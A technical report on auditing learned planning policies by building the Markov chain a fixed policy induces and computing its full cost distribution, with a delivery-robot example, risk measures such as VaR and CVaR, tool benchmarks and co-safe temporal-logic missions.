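# Verifying a Learned Planning Policy through Its Markov Chain and Return Distribution

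## Policies, total cost and why the mean is not enough

A policy is a rule that determines what a robot, vehicle or scheduling program does in each situation it may face. Many policies are now learned through training rather than designed by hand, and anyone who wants to rely on one has to check it afterwards. One way is probabilistic model checking, a branch of formal verification in which a computer calculates the probabilities of events in a mathematical model of a random system. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the field back to work on randomised algorithms in the 1980s and describe its growing overlap with planning and with reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error.

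### Models, policies and runs

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and a set of available actions in each state. For each action in each state, it gives a cost and a probability for every possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the system reached that state. Costs here are non-negative whole numbers and may stand for minutes, money or battery charge.

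The running example is a small delivery problem. A robot leaves a depot, collects a parcel at a pick-up point and must then take it to a drop-off point.

| State | Action | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Leave | 1 | Pick-up point |
| Pick-up point | Long road | 3 | Drop-off |
| Pick-up point | Short road | 1 | Drop-off with probability 0.76, pick-up point with 0.2, ditch with 0.04 |
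| Ditch | Get out | 20 | Drop-off |

The only real choice is at the pick-up point, so the two simplest policies are "always take the long road" and "always take the short road". *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) defines a policy more generally, as a function from everything that has happened so far to a probability for each available action. A policy may therefore choose between the roads at random. It may also use memory, for example by trying the short road once and switching to the long one if the robot ends up back at the pick-up point. A policy is deterministic if it always picks one definite action, and memoryless if it depends only on the current state.

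When a fixed policy chooses every action in an MDP, the result is a Markov chain, a set of states in which each state has a single probability distribution over next states. A Markov chain produced this way is called an induced chain.

A run is one passage through the chain. Its total cost, X, is the sum of the costs of all actions until the mission is complete, which in the example means arrival at the drop-off. Missions with several steps in a set order need temporal logic, a formal language for such conditions. If a run never completes the mission, X is infinite. Since chance decides which run occurs, X is a random variable, and its probability distribution is called the return distribution. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where "return" means the total reward of a run. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adopted it as more correct than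 the earlier "value distribution", and *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023) is a textbook on the subject. Much of that literature uses rewards, where more is better, but X is a cost, so larger values are worse.

### What training adds, and what freezing takes away

A learned policy is usually a neural network that takes state variables as input and outputs a score for each action. The robot performs the action with the highest score. Nobody wrote this rule by hand, and nothing in the training procedure guarantees that it is a good one. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, name the lack of rigorous guarantees as a major barrier to deployment and add that testing alone cannot rule out rare failures. For example, the delivery robot ends up in the ditch in 5% of deliveries by the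 short road, as calculated below, but there is about a 7.7% chance that none of fifty independent trial deliveries ends there.

Checking decisions one at a time is not enough to verify a policy either. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can withstand small disturbances at every single step and still become unsafe over a long run, because errors compound. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) reports a related problem. Gross had language models write and edit the weights of small policy networks directly, without the usual training. In one run, an edit brought a network to 98.4% agreement with a set of known optimal actions but also broke the safety requirement the network was supposed to meet, because it chose wrong actions in a few states that mattered for safety.

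A learned policy can be audited once training has ended, because its weights are then frozen and the network is a fixed function from states to actions, however it was trained. According to *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of learned policies for bridge maintenance, the induced chain fully characterises the policy's observable behaviour, including the probabilities of all outcomes. Gross stresses that a model checker computes a probability over all runs of the chain, up to a small numerical error, whereas simulation only estimates it from a sample. Both statements hold relative to the model. If the true chance of the ditch is 0.08 and the MDP has 0.04, the checker will compute accurate results for a road that differs from the real one. An audit also covers only the weights it examined, so a policy that goes on learning in service needs a new audit when its weights change.

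### The cost of a delivery

Under the long-road policy every delivery costs 1 + 3 = 4.

On the short road, each attempt takes the robot away from the pick-up point with probability 0.76 + 0.04 = 0.8 and leaves it there with probability 0.2, so the probability of exactly n attempts is 0.2ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.8. For any n, the last attempt ends in the ditch with probability 0.04 / 0.8 = 0.05. A delivery with n attempts costs 1 + n if the robot stays out of the ditch and 21 + n if it does not.

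| Total cost | Probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | Straight through |
| 3 | 0.152 | Back once, then through |
| 4 | 0.0304 | Back twice, then through |
| 5 to 21 | 0.0076 | Back three times or more, then through |
| 22 | 0.04 | Ditch on the first attempt |
| 23 | 0.008 | Back once, then ditch |
| 24 or more | 0.002 | Back twice or more, then ditch |

(The table leaves out the runs in which the robot comes back twenty times or more and still avoids the ditch. Their probability is about 10⁻¹⁴. They will matter once, in a moment.)

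The mean, or expected cost, is the sum of each possible cost multiplied by its probability. For the short road it is 3.25, made up of 1 for leaving the depot, 1.25 for the average number of attempts and 20 × 0.05 = 1 for the ditch. This is less than 4, so a planner who minimises the mean takes the short road. But no delivery costs 3.25. About 91% cost 2 or 3, and one in twenty costs 22 or more.

The planner's choice of the short road makes sense for a company that makes a thousand independent deliveries and cares only about the total cost. The short road will cost it about 3,250, against 4,000 for the long road, and the standard deviation of the short road's total is only about 139, so the company is almost certain to save. The case against the mean is strongest when there is no such averaging. Meggendorfer (2022), in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, gives the examples of saving for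 retirement and planning a Mars rover's route. Such a plan is carried out only once, so the law of large numbers doesn't apply and the expectation reveals little about what will happen. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. They also argue against judging by the worst case alone, since a car whose only aim was never to crash would never leave the garage. The worst case is useless for the short road too, because the robot can in principle come back any number of times and the cost has no upper limit.

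### Variance, value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It is 19.3125 for the short road, of which the ditch contributes 19, and 0 for the long road. Variance does reflect the short road's risk, but it counts costs below the mean as heavily as costs equally far above it. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on which of four equally likely disturbances occurs, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same disturbances. The common score "mean plus variance" is 3.75 for the first and 3.4375 for the second, so a robot that minimises the score picks the second controller, even though it never costs less than the first and sometimes costs more.

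Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest cost that a run does not exceed with probability at least α. At level 0.9 the short road has a VaR of 3, because 91.2% of deliveries cost 3 or less. At level 0.95 the VaR is 22. Deliveries without the ditch have probability exactly 0.95, but about 10⁻¹⁴ of them, missing from the table, cost 22 or more. The probability of a cost of at most 21 is therefore just under 0.95, so the VaR is the next cost up. At level 0.949 the VaR is only 6. This sensitivity to small changes in the level makes VaR a somewhat unreliable summary here.

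VaR also does not depend on how large the costs above it are. If the cost of the ditch rose from 20 to 20,000, the VaR at level 0.9 would still be 3, which is better than the long road's 4.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. With whole-number costs the boundary of that share often falls inside a group of runs that all cost the same, so only part of the group should count. Meggendorfer gives a formula that handles this. Writing v for the VaR at level α, it reads

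CVaR = [ P(X > v) × E(X | X > v) + (1 − α − P(X > v)) × v ] / (1 − α),

where E(X | X > v) is the mean cost of the runs that cost more than v. For the short road at level 0.95, v is 22, the probability of a higher cost is 0.01 and the mean of those higher costs is 23.25. The formula gives (0.01 × 23.25 + 0.04 × 22) / 0.05 = 22.25. At level 0.949 the CVaR is 21.94, so the cliff in the VaR is barely a step here.

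| | Short road | Long road |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.25 | 4 |
| Variance | 19.3125 | 0 |
| VaR at 0.9 | 3 | 4 |
| VaR at 0.95 | 22 | 4 |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 13.1 | 4 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 22.25 | 4 |

A planner who minimises CVaR at level 0.95 takes the long road. The choice is the same at much lower levels, because the short road's CVaR exceeds 4 whenever α is above 0.375. Even a planner who minimises the average cost of the worse half of outcomes therefore takes the long road.

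This report follows the convention of Elsayed-Aly, Parker and Feng, in *Distributional Probabilistic Model Checking*, for the levels of both measures. Meggendorfer, and Majumdar and Pavone, label them by the size of the tail instead, so their CVaR at 0.05 is CVaR at level 0.95 here.

In larger problems, how much the results differ between minimizing the mean and minimizing the CVaR depends on the problem. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues computed policies for both aims on five models. In a betting game, the policy with the lowest mean cost had a mean of 61.9 and a CVaR of 98.0, while the policy chosen for its CVaR had a mean of 85.3 and a CVaR of 92.2. The second policy therefore lowered the CVaR by only 5.8 but raised the mean by 23.4. In a grid with scattered obstacles, the two policies had nearly the same results, with means of 402.7 and 402.9 and CVaRs of 479.2 and 478.4. An auditor cannot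 know in advance how much the results will differ, which is a good reason to compute the whole distribution and calculate every measure from it.

### Three meanings of "distributional"

Neighbouring fields use the word for different things, which causes confusion. In this subject it refers to the distribution of total cost, which is a single distribution over numbers for a whole run.

In *Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs*, Akshay, Neysari and Žikelić (2025) use "distribution" to mean the distribution over states at a given time. They treat a decision process under a policy as a function that maps each such distribution to the next, and they verify properties of the resulting sequence, for instance that the probability of a certain state reaches 0.249 infinitely often. For the delivery robot on the short road, the distribution after three steps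 is 0.952 at the drop-off, 0.04 at the pick-up point and 0.008 in the ditch. These probabilities don't show what a delivery costs, because the 0.952 combines deliveries that cost 2, 3 and 22.

"Distribution shift" is something else again: a mismatch between the data or conditions of training and those of deployment. It is among the causes of unsafe behaviour that Marzari and colleagues list for learned policies. A frost that makes the short road slippery would be a case. The cost distribution computed from the old probabilities would then describe a road that no longer exists. (Robotics has a related term, "distributional robustness", for planning against the worst of a whole set of possible probability distributions.)

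### The audit question

An audit needs a yes-or-no question. A natural one is whether a probability stays within a limit, such as P(X > 20) ≤ 0.01, which means that a cost above 20 has probability at most 1%. Engineers already write requirements this way. Kwiatkowska and colleagues quote a computer network requirement that the probability of a server response taking more than one second be at most 0.02. In robotics, such a limit is called a chance constraint. It can also be written in terms of VaR, since P(X > 20) ≤ 0.01 exactly when the VaR at level 0.99 is at most 20.

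The long-road policy passes, since it never costs more than 4. The short-road policy fails clearly, with a probability of 5%.

The question concerns only one fixed policy, whereas model checkers often check whether an MDP meets a requirement under every possible policy. The delivery model would fail that stricter test because some policies take the short road, but that would be no reason to reject a robot that never takes it.

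Like VaR, however, a threshold ignores how large the rare losses are. Take a policy that chooses the short road with probability 0.2 each time the robot is at the pick-up point, and the long road otherwise. The robot goes into the ditch in about 0.83% of deliveries, so the policy passes, and it would still pass if the ditch cost 20,000. Majumdar and Pavone therefore consider chance constraints suitable for events that either happen or do not, such as a collision, but unsuitable where the size of the loss matters. They also report that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk in 2014. An auditor can also put the limit on CVaR. With a limit of 10 on CVaR at level 0.99, for example, this policy would fail, because the robot goes into the ditch in more than four fifths of the worst 1% of deliveries. An auditor can also impose several limits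 at once; *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) studies requirements that combine CVaR with the mean and VaR.

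## How a fixed policy turns a decision process into a Markov chain

The induced chain follows from the MDP and the policy by simple bookkeeping. Write P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. If a deterministic, memoryless policy picks action π(s) in state s, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

P(s, s′) = P(s, π(s), s′),

and the step costs whatever π(s) costs in s.

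For the short-road policy, this means deleting the long road from the table of the delivery problem. Every state in a Markov chain must have a next state, so the drop-off gets a transition to itself with probability 1 and cost 0. Under the long-road policy, the robot never enters the ditch, so three states are enough.

### Policies that choose at random

Many training methods produce a policy that outputs a probability for each action, from which the robot draws its action at random. If π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, then

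P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′).

Each term is the probability that the policy picks a and that a then leads to s′. The formula for deterministic policies is the special case in which one action has probability 1.

Under the policy that chooses the short road with probability 0.2, a robot at the pick-up point reaches the drop-off with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.76 = 0.952, returns to the pick-up point with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and lands in the ditch with probability 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008. These three probabilities form the pick-up point's row in the new chain's transition matrix.

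### Policies with memory

If a policy uses memory, the state alone no longer determines what happens next. The remedy is to make the memory part of the state. Suppose the memory takes one of finitely many values m, and a fixed rule computes the new value m′ after each step. The chain then runs on pairs (s, m), and the probability of moving from (s, m) to (s′, m′) is the sum of π(a | s, m) · P(s, a, s′) over the actions for which the rule produces m′. The new chain has at most as many states as the MDP has states times the number of memory values. (The automaton that tracks progress through a mission enters the chain in the same way.)

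For example, a robot that tries the short road once and then switches to the long one needs a memory with two values, "not tried" and "tried". The pick-up point splits in two:

| State | Action | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, not tried | Leave | 1 | Pick-up point, not tried |
| Pick-up point, not tried | Short road | 1 | Drop-off with probability 0.76, pick-up point (tried) with 0.2, ditch with 0.04 |
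| Pick-up point, tried | Long road | 3 | Drop-off |
| Ditch, tried | Get out | 20 | Drop-off |

A delivery now costs 2 with probability 0.76, 5 with probability 0.2 and 22 with probability 0.04. The mean is 3.4, slightly above the short road's 3.25, and the ditch is a little less likely.

The method fails when the memory can take infinitely many values. Suppose the robot counts its returns to the pick-up point and takes the short road with probability 1/(n + 2) after n returns. Every count needs its own copy of the pick-up point, so the chain is infinite. An auditor can still cut the count off at ten, because the probability of ten returns is below one in ten million. Recurrent neural networks are harder to handle because they carry a list of real numbers from one step to the next, and almost every history produces a different list. On a computer the number of possible lists is finite, but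 a list of 64 32-bit numbers can take 2²⁰⁴⁸ values, which is too many to enumerate. A policy that carries a running risk budget has a similar problem if the budget can take any value.

### How averaging costs ruins the distribution

The formula for random policies contains no costs. Giving each state the average cost of the actions taken there, weighted by their probabilities, produces the wrong distribution of total cost, although it produces the correct mean because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

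Suppose a policy flips a fair coin between two actions that both complete the mission, one with a cost of 0 and the other with a cost of 10. The averaged chain assigns every run the mean cost of 5. It would therefore pass a check that the cost exceeds 8 in at most 1% of runs, even though the true cost is 10 in half of them.

Averaging can also overstate risk. Suppose the coin decides whether a cost of 10 falls on the first step or the second. The total is always 10. In the averaged chain, the first step always costs 5 and the second costs 0 or 10, so the total is 5 or 15. The policy then fails a limit of 12 on the total, even though it carries no risk.

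The delivery robot that takes the short road with probability 0.2 is a less artificial example of the same effect. The average cost of a decision at the pick-up point is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. Using this average gives the correct mean cost of a delivery, 3.875. But the averaged chain also gives 95.2% of deliveries a cost of 3.6, which no real delivery has. If the requirement is that at most 10% of deliveries cost 4 or more, the averaged chain passes with 4.8%. The true figure is 84%, since most deliveries take the long road and cost exactly 4.

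The remedy is to keep the chosen action in the state. The chain then runs on pairs (s, a), where a is the action that the policy has just drawn in s. Each pair has one definite cost, and the transition probabilities are

P((s, a), (s′, a′)) = P(s, a, s′) · π(a′ | s′).

In the example, the pick-up point becomes two states, "pick-up point, long road next" with cost 3 and "pick-up point, short road next" with cost 1. The robot goes from the depot to the first with probability 0.8 and to the second with probability 0.2. Splitting states this way makes the chain larger, with up to one copy of each state per action. An auditor can limit this growth by separating only the actions that differ in cost.

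A deterministic policy avoids this averaging problem as long as the cost depends only on the state and the action, as it does in this report. If the cost also depends on chance, the model itself can average it. In a second *COOL-MC* study, about a blood bank that orders platelets, the model's daily penalty for shortages and expired stock is an expected value over that day's random demand. If a day carries a 1% risk of running ten units short, at 5 points per unit, the model always applies a penalty of 0.5 points instead of applying 50 points on 1% of such days. This is harmless for training, which aims at the mean, and the study's safety results concern the probabilities of events, not the penalties. Finding the distribution of total penalties would require adding the realised demand to the state first.

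### Building the chain on the fly

The formulas suggest writing down the whole MDP and then deleting what the policy never uses. For large models this wastes most of the work, and sometimes the whole MDP does not fit in memory. The alternative is to build only the part that the policy can reach:

1. Put the initial state on a list.
2. Take a state from the list, feed its variables to the neural network and read off the action, or the probability of each action.
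3. Look up in the model where these actions can lead, and add the transitions to the chain.
4. Put every next state that is new on the list, and repeat until the list is empty.

The procedure treats the network as a black box and uses only its outputs, so the number of layers and neurons affects only how long each output takes to compute.

The finished chain goes to a model checker. The studies below all use Storm, which *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes as a decade-old program with a rich set of Python tools that make it easy to combine with other software. COOL-MC, which the bridge and platelet studies are named after, connects the neural network to Storm.

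How much this saves depends on the problem:

| | Full MDP: states | Full MDP: transitions | Induced chain: states | Induced chain: transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platelet orders | 1,684,220 | 20,369,593 | 5,209 | 41,987 |
| Bridge maintenance | 156,579 | 50,915,203 | 27,856 | 227,468 |

The platelet policy reaches about 0.3% of the states. The bridge policy reaches 18%, but its chain has less than half a percent of the full model's transitions, because the full model allows up to 63 combinations of repairs in each state and the policy uses one.

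Both studies could still check the full MDP, which shows the best result any policy could achieve. The best possible platelet policy has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of running out of stock within 200 steps, compared with 2.9% for the trained policy.

The builder also stops at states where the answer to the question is already settled, so the size of the chain depends on the question. The 27,856-state chain in the *COOL-MC* study of bridges was built to compute the probability that a bridge ever fails. The chain for the probability that a bridge is ever in poor condition needed only 5,174 states, because nothing after the first poor rating can change the answer. For an audit of total cost, the builder can stop at states where the mission is complete or has become impossible.

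A check of the chain covers only the states in it. Gross had language models write six small networks for a taxi that must complete two jobs, and all six completed both with probability 1. When he checked the same networks on a model with three jobs, four succeeded with probability 1 and two with probability 0. Those two failed in states that come after the second job, which the first chain did not contain.

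When the network picks an action the model does not allow, such as a repair that exceeds the budget, COOL-MC substitutes the first allowed action in alphabetical order. The chain therefore describes the network together with this rule, and the verification result applies to the real system only if that system has the same rule.

### Gross and Spieker on policies that sample

Earlier versions of COOL-MC handled random policies by taking the most probable action in each state and ignoring the others. Gross and Spieker (2024) replaced this shortcut with the full construction in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They first build a reduced MDP that contains every reachable state and every action to which the policy gives a probability above zero. Then they merge the actions in each state with the formula above and check the resulting chain with Storm.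 In their worked example, the policy chooses "up" in position A with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to position B with probability 0.2, so "up" contributes 0.06 to the chain's transition probability from A to B.

They compared the method with two baselines. The first, which they call "deterministic safety estimates", is the old shortcut. The second, "naive monolithic model checking", ignores the policy and checks the entire MDP, so it gives bounds on what policies can do.

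The tests used three simplified games. In Freeway a chicken crosses a busy road, in Crazy Climber a player climbs a wall while objects fall, and in Avoidance an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid. The policies were networks with two layers of 64 or 1,024 neurons. They were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that produces policies that choose actions probabilistically.

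| Event | Most likely action only | Sampling policy | Entire MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: chicken gets across | **0.7**; 123 states, 340 transitions, 2.5 s | **0.7**; 496 states, 2,000 transitions, 11 s | **1.0**; 496 states, 2,800 transitions, 0.06 s |
| Freeway: chicken turns back to the start | **1.0**; 21 states, 36 transitions, 0.5 s | **1.0**; 272 states, 1,120 transitions, 6 s | **1.0**; 272 states, 1,552 transitions, 0.07 s |
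| Crazy Climber: collision at any time | **0.0**; 8,192 states, 32,768 transitions, 146 s | **1.0**; 40,960 states, 270,336 transitions, 1,313 s | **1.0**; 40,960 states, 385,024 transitions, 0.4 s |
| Avoidance: collision within 100 steps | **0.84**; 625 states, 8,698 transitions, 1.5 s | **0.84**; 15,625 states, 892,165 transitions, 1,325 s | **1.0**; 15,625 states, 1,529,185 transitions, 2.0 s |

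(The bold figures are probabilities.)

In the Crazy Climber row, the shortcut gives a collision probability of 0, while the policy that actually samples has a collision probability of 1. The paper does not explain the size of the gap, but it is probably because collisions count "at any time". If a policy makes a fatal move with probability 0.001 per step, it survives the first hundred steps about 90% of the time, but it is certain to make that move eventually in an endless run. The result of 1 therefore does not show how soon the collision comes. A limit on the number of steps, as in the Avoidance test, would have been more informative.

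The shortcut fails because always taking the most likely action is a different policy from drawing an action at random, and it produces a different chain. If the delivery robot chooses the short road with probability 0.2, its most likely action is the long road. The shortcut therefore gives a cost of exactly 4 and no chance of the ditch, whereas the real robot ends up in the ditch in 0.83% of deliveries. The shortcut can also overstate the risk. If the robot chooses the short road with probability 0.6, the shortcut gives a 5% chance of the ditch, but the true figure is about 2.7%. The shortcut is correct only for a system that always takes the most likely action in service. The platelet study trained its policy with PPO and then analysed it as a deterministic one, so its 2.9% applies to a blood bank that uses the policy deterministically.

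Sampling also removes much of the benefit of building the chain on the fly. Gross and Spieker write that checking the entire MDP involves more states than their method, but in all four of their tests the number of states is the same and the entire MDP only has more transitions. A network trained with PPO normally gives every action at least a tiny probability, so it can reach every state that any policy can reach. The reduction in transitions probably comes from merging actions that lead to the same next state into one transition. This merging doesn't affect the probability of a collision, but it loses the cost of each action, so an audit of the cost distribution would have to keep some of the merged transitions separate.

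### What limits the size of the chain

COOL-MC and its extensions need discrete states and actions, memoryless policies and a model with known probabilities. For models that meet these requirements, the first obstacle is the number of states and transitions. The platelet model grows combinatorially with the capacity of the store and the number of age classes, and even the chain for a single policy can become too large. In some applications, the model is small enough that size is hardly a problem. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), for example, uses a hospital model that Storm could check directly without any policy.

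Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, used the chain to collect a set of relevant states, then measured which neurons in a taxi policy are active together in those states. The chain supplied 12 states for a taxi with one job and 206 for a taxi with two. The analysis pointed to the passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs as the most important inputs for the two-job task. When they cut the network's connections to these inputs, the probability of finishing both jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, as if the taxi were guessing among four destinations. They say that large numbers of states and transitions limit the method.

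The other obstacle is the time the policy takes to answer, because the builder has to query it in every state. In the tests above, Storm's own work took a negligible share of the time, and nearly all of it went into building the chain. The following runs all took place on the same type of processor, so a rough comparison is fair:

| Policy | Task | States | Total time | Time per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
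| Neural network, deterministic | Bridge maintenance | 27,856 | 51 s | 0.002 s |
| Neural network, sampling | Avoidance | 15,625 | 1,325 s | 0.08 s |
| Simulated quantum circuit | Freeway | 496 | 84 s | 0.17 s |
| Language model (Llama 3.2, 3B) | Stock market | 691 | 678 s | 1 s |
| Language model (DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B) | Frozen Lake | 17 | 15,276 s | 899 s |

*Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) builds the chain for a policy computed by a quantum circuit. Each measurement of the circuit yields a random action, so estimating the action probabilities on real hardware would take many measurements. Gross instead simulates the circuit on an ordinary computer, computes π(a | s) directly and inserts it into the usual formula. Hardware noise changes π(a | s), so every noise level produces a new chain. Most noise made the policies worse, but in a small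 skiing task a little energy loss in the circuit raised the probability of success to 27% above that of an ordinary network.

The largest chain had 496 states and took 4 seconds with an ordinary network and 84 seconds with the quantum policy. The simulation limits scaling because its central matrix doubles in height and width with each added quantum bit. The results are also exact only if the assumed noise matches the real noise.

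*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses a language model as the policy. A program describes the current state in a prompt, the model outputs the name of an action, and a parser reads the output. Fixed random seeds ensure that the same prompt always produces the same output, so the policy is deterministic. It is also memoryless, because the prompt contains only the current state. A language-model agent that keeps its conversation history would have the memory problem described above.

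The five models were small and open, with at most about 8 billion parameters. On Frozen Lake, a slippery 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice, four of them fell into the water with a probability of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a conventionally trained network. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had a probability of 0, but its chain has only four states. The shortest path to the goal passes through seven squares, so this policy never reaches it. This failure would be obvious in a cost audit, because the policy's cost is infinite with probability 1.

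The largest chain in that work had 691 states, because the language models were too slow for larger ones. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, needed about 15 minutes per state on Frozen Lake and exceeded the five-hour limit on the stock market task. At 15 minutes per state, the bridge chain would take more than nine months.

Gross avoids this problem in the 2026 work on networks written by language models. The language model answers only a handful of calls, and the builder then queries the finished network. The largest MDP in these experiments had 16,496 states. The limit is now the size of the network, because the language model must write out every weight. With two hidden layers of 32 neurons, 40 of the 95 answers already had the wrong shape, mostly because a matrix had one or two rows too many or too few.

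## Stating missions in co-safe temporal logic

So far a delivery has counted as complete once the robot reaches the drop-off. This works only because every route to the drop-off leads through the pick-up point. If the road out of the depot passed the drop-off first, the rule would count a delivery before the robot had collected anything. Linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe infinite sequences of states, is the usual way to state the order of the steps exactly.

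The basic elements of LTL are labels, facts that either hold or do not hold in a state. In the delivery problem the pick-up point carries the label *pick*, the drop-off *drop* and the ditch *ditch*. The depot has no label. Formulas combine labels with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and temporal operators:

| Formula | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| X a | next | a holds at the next step |
| a U b | until | b holds now or at some later step, and a holds at every step before that |
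| F a | eventually | a holds now or at some later step; short for "true U a" |
| G a | always | a holds now and at every later step; short for ¬F¬a |

Here a and b can be formulas, so operators nest. The delivery mission is F(pick ∧ F drop), which requires the robot to reach the pick-up point and eventually reach the drop-off from there. The formula F pick ∧ F drop also requires both visits but allows them in either order. Because "eventually" includes the present, reaching a single state with both labels would satisfy either formula. To require the drop-off to come strictly later, the mission can be written as F(pick ∧ X F drop).

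### Good prefixes

Runs are infinite, but a mission's cost must be summed up to a definite stopping point. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2001) defines the relevant terms. A good prefix of a formula is a finite beginning of a run after which the formula holds however the run continues. A formula is co-safe if every run that satisfies it has a good prefix. A formula is a safety formula if every run that violates it has a bad prefix, a finite beginning after which the formula fails however the run continues.

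| Mission | Formula | Co-safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up, then drop off | F(pick ∧ F drop) | Yes |
| Never enter the ditch | G ¬ditch | No |
| Avoid the ditch until the drop-off | ¬ditch U drop | Yes |
| Recharge again and again | G F recharge | No |
| Stay out of the ditch for the next two steps | ¬ditch ∧ X ¬ditch ∧ X X ¬ditch | Yes |

"Never enter the ditch" is not co-safe because, however long the robot has stayed out, some continuation puts it in. This is true even for the long-road policy, whose chain contains no ditch, because co-safety depends on the formula alone. The definition covers every possible sequence of labels, including those the chain can't produce. No finite run completes this mission, so there is no step at which its cost is final. An auditor can still compute the probability that the robot never enters the ditch as 1 minus the probability of F ditch, which is co-safe.

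Adding an end point solves the problem. "Avoid the ditch until the drop-off" has a good prefix that ends when the robot arrives, and what it does afterwards doesn't matter. The time-bounded version of "always" abbreviates a finite list of conditions, so nothing that happens after the last one can change whether the formula holds.

"Recharge again and again" has neither good nor bad prefixes, because any finite run can be continued with either endless recharges or none. As Xuan and Wang (2026) explain in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, a model checker handling such formulas has to analyse which states a run visits infinitely often, not just whether it reaches a target. Requiring at least a fixed number of recharges is co-safe, however. For two, the formula is F(recharge ∧ X F recharge), where the X prevents one visit from counting twice.

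A simple test covers most missions. A formula is co-safe if, after every "not" is moved inward until it stands directly in front of a label, the formula contains only labels, negated labels, "true", ∧, ∨, X, U and F. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026), a program that computes policies for systems with unknown dynamics, accepts only missions of this form. Some co-safe formulas fail the test, such as F drop ∨ G ¬drop, which contains an "always" but is co-safe because it holds on every run. Deciding co-safety for arbitrary formulas is PSPACE-complete, which means roughly that no known algorithm is fast on all long formulas.

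It is easy to misjudge whether a requirement stated in words is co-safe. "If the robot visits region C, it must visit region D afterwards" is not co-safe under the definition in Xuan and Wang's paper, although the paper lists it as an example. A run that never visits C satisfies the requirement, but at every point a continuation could still visit C and then never D. As with the ditch, the requirement needs an end. One co-safe version for the delivery robot is (¬ditch U drop) ∨ F(ditch ∧ F workshop), which means that the robot either reaches the drop-off without having been in the ditch, or enters the ditch and visits a workshop afterwards.

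### The automaton and the product chain

For every co-safe formula there is a deterministic finite automaton, a small machine with finitely many states that reads the labels of a run one step at a time and reaches an accepting state once the mission is complete. Badings and colleagues leave the translation to an existing program called Spot. For F(pick ∧ F drop) it is easy to do by hand, and three states are enough:

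| Automaton state | Labels it reads | Next automaton state |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No *pick* | Empty |
| Empty | *pick* without *drop* | Loaded |
| Empty | *pick* and *drop* together | Delivered |
| Loaded | No *drop* | Loaded |
| Loaded | *drop* | Delivered |
| Delivered | Anything | Delivered |

"Delivered" is the accepting state, and the automaton never leaves it, since nothing can undo a good prefix.

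The product chain joins this automaton to the induced chain. Its states are pairs (s, q) of a chain state s and an automaton state q. Write L(s′) for the labels of s′ and δ(q, L(s′)) for the state that the automaton enters from q after reading them. The transition probabilities are

P((s, q), (s′, q′)) = P(s, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The automaton adds no randomness, so every run of the induced chain corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability and costs.

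In the original delivery problem the product has as many reachable states as the chain, because the robot's position already shows how far the mission has got. Now suppose that the road from the depot leads past the drop-off. Leaving the depot costs 1 and takes the robot to the drop-off, and driving on to the pick-up point costs another 1. From there the robot takes the short road as before. The product grows step by step:

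1. The robot starts at the depot. The automaton reads the depot's labels first, finds none and stays in "empty", so the first product state is (depot, empty).
2. The robot reaches the drop-off. The automaton reads *drop*, but from "empty" this label changes nothing. The next product state is (drop-off, empty).
3. At the pick-up point the automaton reads *pick* and moves to "loaded".
4. The short road leads to (drop-off, delivered) with probability 0.76, back to (pick-up point, loaded) with 0.2 and to (ditch, loaded) with 0.04.
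5. From the ditch the robot gets to (drop-off, delivered). Construction stops at this state, which receives a transition to itself at cost 0.

| Product state | Cost | Next product state |
|---|---|---|
| Depot, empty | 1 | Drop-off, empty |
| Drop-off, empty | 1 | Pick-up point, loaded |
| Pick-up point, loaded | 1 | Drop-off, delivered with probability 0.76; pick-up point, loaded with 0.2; ditch, loaded with 0.04 |
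| Ditch, loaded | 20 | Drop-off, delivered |
| Drop-off, delivered | 0 | Drop-off, delivered |

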